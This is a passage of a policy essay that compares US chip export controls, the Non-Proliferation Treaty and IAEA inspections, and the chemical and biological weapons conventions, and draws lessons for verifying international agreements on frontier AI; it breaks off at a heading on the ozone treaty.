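Supporters of the controls point to China's limited chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it wouldn't reach half of Nvidia's output. CFR also calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give the country more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. Anthropic argues that a lack of compute is what holds Chinese laboratories back, though it competes with those laboratories and benefits from the controls.

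An essay in Lawfare calls the chip controls a cautionary tale, because the gap between US and Chinese models narrowed during three years of tightening and denying China chips may have sped this up. Britain's AI Security Institute found, according to NDTV, that the best Chinese open-weight models now match closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. The Lawfare essay also says that Chinese models rose from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, to about 61 per cent among the top models. But traffic is a poor measure of capability, since people often choose these models because they are cheap.

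The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, so its narrowing doesn't show that they failed. Their effect can be roughly estimated. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same delay, the institute's 13 months come to about 3¼ months per doubling. Controls that cut China's compute to a quarter of what it would have been would then add about 6.5 months before accounting for distillation, and perhaps half that after. Nobody knows how large the cut was, but on these numbers even very effective chip controls would delay Chinese models by months rather than many years.

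The claim that the controls hastened China's self-sufficiency in chips is also plausible. They push Chinese developers onto Huawei's chips, and Huawei can use the faults those developers report to improve its software and next designs. Epoch AI describes this feedback loop but considers it still at an early stage, since Chinese laboratories choose Nvidia when they can. Beijing had also made self-sufficiency in chips a goal years before 2022, so some of the investment would have happened anyway. The controls most likely slowed China this decade and gave it a stronger reason to become independent in the next one. That trade-off is good for anyone who expects the decisive period in AI to come before 2030, but looks much worse to someone who expects a longer contest.

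### What a lead is worth

Even if the controls have kept China behind, they haven't given Chinese developers any reason to test their models more carefully. A sanction changes conduct when the target knows what it must do to avoid it. No safety measure Beijing could adopt would end the chip controls, and the rules have changed too often for anyone to be sure what would end them.

| Date | Change in US policy |
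|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced AI chips |
| October 2023 | Wider and tighter controls |
| December 2024 | Controls on fast memory |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the earlier rules |
| May 2025 | Repeal of a rule limiting chip exports to many more countries, days before it took effect |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction |
| January 2026 | A route to licences for the more powerful H200 |

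The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) says that the January decision and a push in Congress to restrict remote access sent mixed signals about US aims. According to ServerNews, the H200 licences require exporters to show that American buyers won't face shortages, and require Chinese customers to have procedures for obeying the export rules and to submit the chips for independent testing in the United States. None of these conditions concerns how the buyer tests or secures the models it trains.

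The best safety argument for the controls is that a lead gives American developers time to be careful. Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In Roussel and colleagues' race model, too, a leader can sometimes pause while the laggard races. A delay of a few months could also help defenders fix software before a hostile government gets a model that can attack it.

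But a lead over China improves safety only if developers use it to slow down. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. OpenAI's two pauses in 2026 lasted less than a month in total, while the estimated lead over China was more than six months, so the size of the lead doesn't seem to have limited them. OpenAI's nearest rivals are also American, and competition with them may matter more. Chip controls do not reduce that competition. A bigger lead could even make China less careful. Players in the laboratory race game became more willing to take unsafe steps when they fell behind, although the behavior of students in an experiment is weak evidence of how the Chinese government would act.

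Washington could offer the chips it now withholds in return for safety tests or inspections. A concentrated chip supply chain would also make it easier to check who has how much compute. But the offer of chips may lose value over time. After the United States lifted its restriction on the H20, China restricted imports of the chip, and Heffernan cites reports that Beijing has told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic AI chips. If Huawei catches up, the United States will have much less to offer.

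## Nuclear material: inspections, technical aid and the Security Council

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, trades technology for inspections. It lets the five states that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) keep them for now. In return, those states promised to work towards disarmament and to help other members with civil nuclear technology. Every other member promised never to acquire nuclear weapons. Many of them thought this unfair, and according to Arms Control Association's *The NPT at 50*, the Argentines called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". Almost every state joined anyway, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did, and all three built nuclear weapons.

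The treaty relies on an older organisation, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), for inspections, and many proposals for an AI inspectorate take the agency as their model. States founded it in 1957, hoping that help with civil nuclear power would make weapons less attractive. According to Brown (2012), in *Controlling the ‘Absolute Weapon’*, member states debate in a Board of Governors, while the staff run an aid programme and check that nobody diverts civil material to weapons.

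### From a declaration to the Security Council

Each member without nuclear weapons signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and declares all its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Plant operators keep accounts, which the agency audits much as an accountant audits a warehouse. For each plant and period,

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

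The amount of material unaccounted for should be zero, within measurement error. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to monitor the material between visits. They use a threshold called the "significant quantity", roughly what a state needs for a first bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

This works well at a power reactor, where inspectors can count the fuel rods, but less well at a plant that handles material as powder or liquid. If such a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, could go missing without looking unusual. According to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*, the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field last year at over 1,400 facilities. That is about ten days per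 facility.

Accounting can't find material that a state never declared. The Additional Protocol, a 1997 supplementary agreement, is meant to help inspectors find it. States that accept the protocol must also report on uranium mines, nuclear research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and take swabs, which can pick up tiny traces of uranium. Most states have accepted the protocol, but it is optional, so a government that is hiding nuclear activities can refuse it.

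When the evidence points to a breach, the Board votes on whether the state is in non-compliance. If it finds that the state is, the agency's statute requires it to report the state to the UN Security Council. The statute sets no deadline, and ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) explains that the Board has a lot of discretion over when a violation becomes reportable. The agency itself can do little more than cut off aid and suspend a member's privileges. Harsher measures must come from the Council, where a binding decision needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member.

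The five permanent members of the Security Council are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons. Each can veto UN sanctions against itself or its allies. The International Atomic Energy Agency can make it more likely that a breach is detected, but whether anyone punishes it depends on relations among the great powers.

### Iraq, where the accounts were in order

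Iraq was a member of the treaty, and IAEA inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear centre, Tuwaitha, without finding a serious problem. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons programmes and gave inspectors much wider powers. They found a large secret effort to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors previously had no right to enter. The earlier inspections had missed it because most of the work used uranium that Iraq had not declared.

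This was a failure of detection that came to light only through a war. The main response, the Additional Protocol, took six years. Roberts, in *Can IAEA Safeguards Work if Nuclear Power Grows*, credits the agency with detecting only one of the violations under review, North Korea's. Roberts also doubts that better technology would be enough, because the agency has conflicting goals and safeguards can't be relied on to react fast enough once a state starts diverting material.

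With the wider powers, the inspectors did much better. By 1998 they had dismantled what remained of Iraq's nuclear programme, and in March 2003 the agency reported no evidence that Iraq had revived it. The United States and its allies invaded within two weeks. Other governments must have noticed that the inspectors' finding was correct but did not prevent the invasion.

### North Korea leaves

In North Korea the inspectors caught the violation early. The government declared in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once, but the agency's samples indicated that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to examine two waste sites, North Korea refused, and in 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. The Board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which urged the country to cooperate but imposed no penalty.

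The United States then negotiated its own deal with North Korea. North Korea suspended its withdrawal and, from 1994, froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. IAEA inspectors monitored the freeze for about eight years. The freeze broke down in late 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006. The Council imposed broad sanctions only after the test.

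A member may legally leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty if it gives three months' notice and explains which extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea argued that it needed to wait only one more day, because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal the day before the notice would have taken effect.

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that no state other than North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty, and that no state has succeeded in producing nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. The second claim is true but generous to the treaty, since North Korea separated some of its plutonium while it was a member. Its withdrawal at least gave the world more than three years' warning before its first nuclear test, but nobody used that time to prevent the test.

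### Iran: a deal that got round the veto

Iran is the longest test of the procedure. The Board reported it to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation into undeclared activities. The Council told Iran to halt some of its nuclear work and, when Iran didn't, passed a series of sanctions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). China and Russia voted for those sanctions. Later American and European restrictions on Iran's oil and banks did more damage.

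In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers to limit enrichment to 3.67 per cent, get rid of about 98 per cent of its enriched uranium and apply the Additional Protocol, in exchange for relief from sanctions. The deal also prevented permanent members of the Security Council from using their veto to block the return of UN sanctions. If one party complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision.

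The agency repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. The United States still left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. The inspections had worked, but Iran was no longer getting the sanctions relief it had been promised for keeping the deal. It began to exceed the limits in 2019, and from 2021 it enriched some uranium to 60 per cent, a short technical step from the roughly 90 per cent needed for weapons.

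On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance because Iran had failed to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* reports that Israel attacked the next day and the United States soon joined in. Iranian officials blame the agency for giving Israel a justification, according to TRT World's *IAEA*. The vote can hardly have caused the attack, since Israel must have planned an operation of that size long before. But other governments may now worry that what they tell inspectors will help an attacker choose targets.

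Before the attack Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, that contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for the ten or so bombs the agency mentions, using the yardstick of 25 kg per bomb. How much survived is unclear, though the agency believes more than 200 kg remains at one site. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants, which sanctions had never done. They also ended monitoring of the most dangerous material, because Iran suspended cooperation within weeks.

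Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 mechanism that autumn, and Russia and China could not stop the UN sanctions from returning. Iran responded by declaring void an agreement on resuming inspections that it had reached with the agency that month, according to Israel National News' *IAEA chief warns Iran standoff nearing breaking point*. In a note published by Mehr News, Iran's mission in Vienna argues that the returned sanctions have no legal basis and that some permanent members also reject them. The mechanism prevented a veto, but it couldn't make Russia and China enforce sanctions they regard as void.

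Inspectors had visited all 13 undamaged declared facilities by January 2026, but none of the three bombed ones. A second war began on 28 February. Under an interim deal that June, Iran was to dilute its stockpile under IAEA supervision and the United States was to waive sanctions. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told journalists that inspections of the enrichment sites would happen (WSOC-TV's *UN nuclear agency boss says inspectors will visit Iran's nuclear sites*), but they have not happened.

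The Board reported Iran to the Security Council on 9 September 2026, fifteen months after the finding and after three postponements. Twenty-three states voted in favour, eight abstained, and Russia, China and Niger voted against. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that Iran's foreign ministry blamed any non-compliance on the American and Israeli attacks. That is a fair point about access to bombed buildings, and Iran's mission adds that the country's safeguards agreement has no rules for wartime. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the original finding, which concerned traces that the agency had been investigating since 2018.

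Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group called the IAEA board's referral of Iran to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" because Russia and China can veto any new sanctions (Khaleej Times' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026)). Both countries voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda in late October, but vetoes don't apply to procedural votes, so IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi could still speak. He told the Council that the agency had seen no sign of Iran rebuilding the bombed sites, but that satellites can't replace inspectors on the ground (RTTNews' *IAEA Calls For Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Inspectors were working only at the Bushehr power plant. In a report on 13 November, the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News'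 *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

### Did the treaty reduce proliferation?

Three troubled cases are a poor guide to a treaty with about 190 members, because states that quietly give up on the bomb don't make the news. Statistical studies try to count those states too. Of 13 such studies, six found that treaty membership was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship, according to a tally by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu reproduced in CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*.

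*Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (Fuhrmann and Lupu, 2016) compares members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with non-members in each year. It estimates how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances, and matches members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures. In a given year, a non-member had an estimated 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons, nearly six times the 1.14 per cent chance for a member.

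Von Stein's objection about the IMF's rules also applies here, because governments choose whether to join the treaty. Some never wanted the bomb and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted it, signed under pressure and then found that inspectors and the threat of sanctions stood in the way. A third group signed under one leader and regretted it under the next. The treaty constrains only the last two groups, but all three have reason to claim they never wanted the bomb. CSIS doubts that any statistical method can fully separate them. Few states have sought the bomb, and those that did kept the dates secret, so recoding a handful of cases can change a study's result.

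But a hidden difference would have to be large to explain the whole gap. If the treaty did nothing, and each year 10 per cent of the governments that secretly want the bomb pursue it while the others never do, about two thirds of non-members would have to want it, compared with about one in nine members, even though the matching had paired states that looked similar. Fuhrmann and Lupu's checks also suggest that only a large bias could reverse their finding. The treaty probably did reduce proliferation, though perhaps by less than the sixfold difference implies.

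Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, looked at the threat of American sanctions instead. In the late 1970s Congress made this threat credible by passing laws that required penalties for states seeking the bomb. Miller analysed countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, compiled a new set of American sanctions episodes, and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese weapons programmes in detail. Sanctions rarely stopped a programme already under way, but since the late 1970s, states that depended on the United States for trade or security have been less likely to start one.

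These findings fit together because of a selection effect. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb, and seven of them depend heavily on the United States. A credible threat of sanctions persuades those seven not to start. The other three go ahead, suffer sanctions and carry on. Someone who counts only the sanctions imposed will find three failures in three cases and miss the seven programmes that the threat prevented. On this account, we would expect sanctions to fail against states like Iran and North Korea, which had little American trade or protection to lose.

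The three cases also make inspections look less effective than they are. If inspections deter most potential cheats, inspectors will spend their time on the ones that weren't deterred.

### Aid that can feed a weapons programme

The technical aid promised under the treaty may work against its aim of preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow compared the technical aid that states received from the IAEA with those states' later weapons activity. They found that countries receiving aid related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and handling used fuel, were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. This could happen because engineers who learn to process uranium for a reactor know much of what they need to process it for a bomb.

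The causation could just as easily run the other way. A government that already wants a bomb has a good reason to ask for fuel-cycle aid, which trains its scientists under a peaceful pretext. The association would then reflect which governments ask for aid, and cutting that aid might only send them to another supplier. Still, India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, so aid can contribute to a weapons program, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

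Hymans (2011) takes nearly the opposite view, arguing from a study of Yugoslavia under Tito that civil nuclear cooperation may often hamper a developing country's ability to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* offers a way to reconcile some of this evidence. In its account, energy programmes seldom lead to weapons largely because governments that feared proliferation took countermeasures. On that reading, aid is fairly safe when somebody supervises the recipient and can punish misuse, and much less safe otherwise.

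The offer of aid surely helped attract countries to the NPT, as it has to environmental treaties. But unlike money for cleaner air, nuclear aid can contribute to the harm the treaty is meant to prevent. An AI body that rewarded its members with advanced chips would face a more serious version of this problem, since the same chip can run a hospital's software or help train a dangerous model.

### American pressure or international inspection?

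Many scholars think the United States did most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and the IAEA did rather little. According to Bell (2023), the United States imposed sanctions, gained leverage over other countries' civil nuclear programmes, pressed reluctant states to join the treaty and persuaded Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan to give up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union. American alliances also helped, because an ally under American protection has less need for its own nuclear weapons and more to lose if that protection ends. In a book that Amadae, Miller and colleagues discuss in a roundtable, Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the regime succeeded mainly because the United States led it and backed it with force, and warns that it could collapse if American power declines.

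The cases of South Korea and Taiwan support this view. South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium, but dropped the idea in the mid-1970s under heavy American pressure. In Taiwan, the decisive information came from a senior nuclear scientist spying for the CIA, not from an inspector, and the United States had the programme shut down in 1988. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), a doctoral thesis, uses the Taiwanese case to argue that a threat can stop even a programme already under way, provided the state depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

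American pressure isn't the full explanation either. Miller's critics, in a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for reviews of security scholarship, object that the Soviet Union worked towards the same goal, and that the countries selling nuclear technology formed a suppliers' group in the mid-1970s to restrict the market. A state may give up because it can't buy the equipment, whatever it thinks of American sanctions. All of this happened within about a decade, so the effects are hard to separate.

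The pressure also worked partly through the treaty. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975, while the United States was pressing it to abandon the French plant. Ratification brought in inspectors and turned a private promise to Washington into a legal duty to the treaty's other members. A later government that changed its mind would have had to expel the inspectors openly, which would have revealed its plans to the countries most likely to punish it.

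Inspections can also persuade states that don't trust American intelligence, and Iraq in 2003 gave them good reason not to. China and Russia voted for sanctions on Iran between 2006 and 2010, and it is hard to imagine them doing so on the word of the United States alone. In 2026 they had the agency's finding and still refused, so the finding seems to have been necessary for UN sanctions but far from sufficient. Kaplow (2015) argues that punishment also depends on the violator's wider record of treaty membership, which states consider before they decide whether enforcing the rules is worthwhile.

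Another weakness of pressure is that a government has little reason to comply if it expects punishment either way, even under perfect inspections. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, argues that the United States has repeatedly punished adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes, and names Iraq, Iran, Libya and North Korea. Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. A careful AI developer has a similarly weak incentive to comply if it may be shut down anyway.

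The IAEA probably made cheating easier to detect, and the United States raised the consequences, at least for its own allies and clients. That combination would be difficult to reproduce for frontier AI. South Korea needed American soldiers and trade, but neither the United States nor China depends in that way on a stronger power that could make it accept inspections. The five nuclear powers never had to accept the inspections they demanded of everyone else, and each kept a veto over any UN punishment. An AI agreement would have to bind the strongest states first, since most frontier developers are in them.

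## Chemical and biological weapons: one ban with inspectors, one without

The bans on chemical and biological weapons apply to every member, unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China belong to both bans, and under the chemical ban all three have let international inspectors into their military sites and private factories. An AI agreement would have to achieve something similar.

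The chemical and biological weapons conventions both forbid developing, producing and stockpiling these weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the chemical ban, but nobody checks compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Biological Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1997 | 1975 |
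| Members | 193 | 187 (in 2024) |
| Declarations | Compulsory, and inspectors check them | Annual reports that nobody checks |
| Routine inspections | Weapons sites and private chemical plants | None |
| Inspections on demand | Any member can request one anywhere in another member's territory | None |
| Trade with non-members | Limits on listed chemicals | No special limits |
| Permanent staff | Around 500 | A support unit with four posts |

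*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from a set of case studies that inspection powers have been vital to the OPCW and that the lack of them undermined the biological weapons ban. This is probably partly right, but the conventions also differ in the weapons they cover, when states negotiated them and the industries they affect, so inspections can't explain the whole difference in outcomes.

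### Inspecting a plant without taking its secrets

The chemical convention bans every toxic chemical intended as a weapon and sorts the ones most worth watching into three lists. Nerve agents such as sarin, which have almost no civilian use, are on the strictest list. The loosest list covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. Companies that handle listed chemicals above set amounts report to their government, which passes the information to the OPCW.

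The OPCW can routinely inspect about 5,000 plants worldwide and visits roughly 240 in a normal year. At that rate, inspectors reach the average plant about once every twenty years, though they visit riskier plants more often. They give two to five days' notice, and their checks are fairly narrow, covering whether the plant makes what it declared and whether there is any sign of a banned weapon.

Managed access is the set of rules that lets a company answer this question without revealing much else. The rules are most detailed for inspections on demand, but routine visits work in a similar way. The inspectors agree with their hosts on where they will go. Staff can then put away documents, cover sensitive equipment and log off computers. The company can also limit the analysis of samples to whether a listed chemical is present. The inspectors' instruments can be set to hide all other results,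 including any that would reveal a secret new compound. A company that doesn't want inspectors in every room can let them choose a few to enter. A government that restricts access still has to make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' doubts by other means.

The United States wanted more protection than this, so its 1998 implementing law allows the president to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad. Inspections would be much less useful if every member did the same.

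AI companies also worry that inspectors would expose their secrets. Managed access is better suited to narrow questions, such as whether a training run used more than a permitted amount of compute. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a global regime built around limits of this kind, modelled partly on the chemical convention. To answer the much broader question of whether a model is dangerous, an evaluator may need extensive access to it.

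### The inspection nobody has requested

Under the convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection, and the accused state has no right to refuse. According to Wasil and colleagues, the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote to do so within 12 hours. That takes 31 votes, so 11 members can keep an inspection going. By contrast, a single veto can block UN sanctions.

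No member has requested a challenge inspection in almost thirty years. The power to request one may still have deterred some cheating. But several governments have publicly accused Syria and Russia of serious breaches without requesting an inspection of either. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, and it risks a challenge in return. It would also look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, which could happen even if the accusation were true. Inspectors may also wait up to four and a half days after arriving in the country before they can enter the site. Traces of a nerve agent may survive four days of cleaning, but an AI developer could delete the records of a training run in minutes.

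An AI body could avoid part of this problem by letting its own staff decide when to make surprise visits, so that no government has to accuse another. Governments would probably find that harder to accept, since they would lose control over when inspections happen.

### Destroying the declared weapons

The United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition in Kentucky on 7 July 2023. By then the OPCW had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons that its members had declared (OPCW, 2023). Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction* puts the American stockpile at nearly 30,000 tonnes and the Russian one at roughly 40,000, so the two countries accounted for more than nine tenths of the declared total. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the convention.

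This is an impressive result, but much of it might have happened without the convention. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, called the American stockpile obsolete. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of it in 1985, eight years before states signed the convention, and Washington and Moscow had agreed in 1990 to make deep cuts. Modern armies have masks and protective suits, gas can blow back on the side that uses it, and precise conventional weapons are often more useful. In terms of the compliance condition, neither country had much to gain from cheating.

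India is better evidence that the convention had an effect. It had denied having chemical weapons, but after joining it declared a stockpile of about 1,000 tonnes and destroyed it under inspection. A government that only wanted to look respectable could have kept quiet about the stockpile and hoped nobody would find it.

The United States and Russia both missed the final deadline of 2012, Russia by five years and the United States by eleven. Destroying old munitions safely was slow and expensive, and many Americans who lived near the stockpiles opposed incinerators. Other members asked for progress reports but didn't punish either country. Chayes and Chayes favor managing this kind of breach over punishing it. This approach worked, apparently because both governments wanted to finish destroying their stockpiles.

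### Syria and Russia

Patience doesn't disarm a government that wants to keep its weapons. In August 2013, a sarin attack on a suburb of Damascus killed more than 1,000 people. Bashar al-Assad's government then joined the convention under American and Russian pressure and surrendered its declared arsenal, which averted Western military strikes, according to The National's *Syria regains voting rights at UN chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). The threat of force got Syria to join, and the OPCW supplied the staff and procedures to remove about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals during a civil war, which left Assad with far less to use.

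But the government had hidden part of its programme. Investigators later found that its air force had gone on to use sarin and chlorine against civilians. Chlorine is especially hard to control because any country may keep it for ordinary purposes such as treating water.

The OPCW's members suspended Syria's voting rights in April 2021, the first time they had done so to any member. i24NEWS's *OPCW restores Syria's voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the penalty largely symbolic, which seems right. Assad was fighting to stay in power, and losing a vote in The Hague hardly affected him. Anything harsher had to come from the Security Council, where Russia protected him with its veto, or from individual governments.

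After Assad fell in December 2024, Syria's new government let inspectors into sites that his government had never declared. By May 2026 they had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. Associated Press' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026) reports that Syria originally declared 26 locations and that the OPCW suspects about 100 more. The OPCW had doubted the declaration for years, but, as in Iraq in 1991, inspectors could examine much of the hidden programme only after a war had changed who controlled access. The OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026, a day after the United States said it would remove the country from its list of state sponsors of terrorism. Removal from the list was probably a far bigger reward for the new government than the vote.

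Russia's case shows that verifying the destruction of a declared stockpile can reveal little about a small secret programme. The OPCW confirmed in September 2017 that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Six months later, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the fatal poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny in 2024, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Inspectors of factories and stockpiles are very unlikely to notice the tiny amount of poison needed for an assassination.

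### The Soviet programme under the biological ban

The Soviet Union was one of the biological convention's three official custodian governments. From 1973, a year after signing, it ran a secret weapons programme called Biopreparat. Wasil and colleagues report that the programme employed more than 50,000 people, produced huge quantities of anthrax and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

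In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States suspected the truth but couldn't prove it, and the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. Western governments learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from two defectors, Vladimir Pasechnik in 1989 and Ken Alibek in 1992.

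Iraq's case suggests that inspectors might have caught it. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors noticed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the nutrient mix in which laboratories grow bacteria, than its hospitals could plausibly need. About 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents for weapons, and it disclosed much more after a senior official defected that August. Inspectors can therefore detect a large biological programme, but in Iraq they needed four years, even with the powers they had gained through the war.

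States negotiated the biological convention without inspectors partly because the Soviet Union, one of its most important members, would not have signed otherwise. In 1972 it was still refusing most on-site checks of any weapons. By the time states finished the chemical convention, the Cold War was over. The same political change that made inspections acceptable also made the weapons less attractive, so it is hard to separate the effect of inspections from the effect of the weapons' reduced appeal.

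The biological ban hasn't been a complete failure. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared, and that the convention played a major part in this. The weapons' drawbacks probably also limited their spread, since they act slowly, are hard to aim and can infect the side that uses them. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed and without inspections.

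### Why biology is harder to check

Nuclear inspectors can compare what enters a plant with what leaves it because plutonium doesn't multiply, but bacteria do. With enough nutrients, a milligram of bacteria that doubles every half hour would become about a kilogram in ten hours. A state therefore doesn't need a large stockpile, and inspectors can learn little from what it holds today about what it could have next week. The tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons.

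Frontier AI resembles both cases. Training a model takes a large building full of expensive chips, which inspectors could find and visit as they do chemical plants. But once the model is trained, copying its weights is even easier than growing bacteria. Inspections would probably work much better before or during training than afterwards.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

Members of the biological convention have tried to add inspections. A group of government experts called VEREX studied possible checks in the early 1990s. At a special conference in 1994, members generally supported a legally binding instrument, with declarations, visits and inspections among its important elements. A negotiating body called the Ad Hoc Group then spent more than six years drafting a protocol.

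The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities". The government also worried that visits would expose companies' proprietary information and its own biodefence research. It was very hard to meet both objections, because more intrusive visits would have caught more cheating but also exposed more secrets.

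Industry had been far more supportive of the chemical convention. American chemical makers helped design and test its inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify it. They wanted to distance themselves from poison gas, and they expected to lose export sales under the convention's trade limits if the United States stayed out. The drug companies had no comparable sales at risk, and their trade association opposed routine visits.

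Managed access probably also protects a chemical company's secrets better than a drug company's. Inspectors can test a sample for sarin without learning what else is in it. But a drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe itself, and an inspector could take the product by taking a few cells. Model weights are vulnerable in the same way, so inspectors would need to test a model on the developer's machines and take away only the results.

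Inspections are a large part of the reason governments can believe that 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons have been destroyed. They had much less to do with the owners' decision to destroy them, since obsolete weapons, the end of the Cold War and a supportive industry all helped. Neither convention stopped a government determined to keep a secret programme. It is reasonable to guess that inspectors would have made Biopreparat smaller or exposed it sooner, because a programme with 50,000 staff is hard to hide from regular visitors, but two conventions are too few to quantify the effect of inspections.

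### The talks in Geneva

The protocol's failure led to 21 years of deadlock over verification, until members of the biological convention agreed in 2022 to set up a working group on strengthening it. The group decides by consensus, so any member can block its report. It failed to agree on a report in December 2025 and made only modest progress in February 2026.

By the end of the August 2026 session, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But no member has to honour any of it until all members accept the whole text. Iran and Russia had raised objections in earlier sessions, and in August the United States questioned the wording on whether verification might be legally binding. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes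 another dispute, between states that want easier access to biological technology and states that want to keep their right to refuse exports.

The BWC Working Group's last session opens on 7 December 2026 and lasts five days. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that the whole process could implode without an agreement. Even an agreement wouldn't create inspectors. An October 2025 draft by the group proposes another working group to develop verification measures. The new group would also decide by consensus and would report to a conference expected in 2032. The draft would raise the support unit's staff from four to seven.

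## The ozone layer: trade bans and payments

American chemical makers backed the chemical weapons ban partly because they expected to lose exports if the United States stayed outside it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, puts similar pressure on every country and provides money for those that can't easily afford to comply. Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer and cataracts. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in aerosol sprays, refrigerators and insulating foam, destroy this ozone. CFCs do the same damage wherever they come from, so a country that cuts its emissions bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with everyone else.

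### A trade ban and a fund

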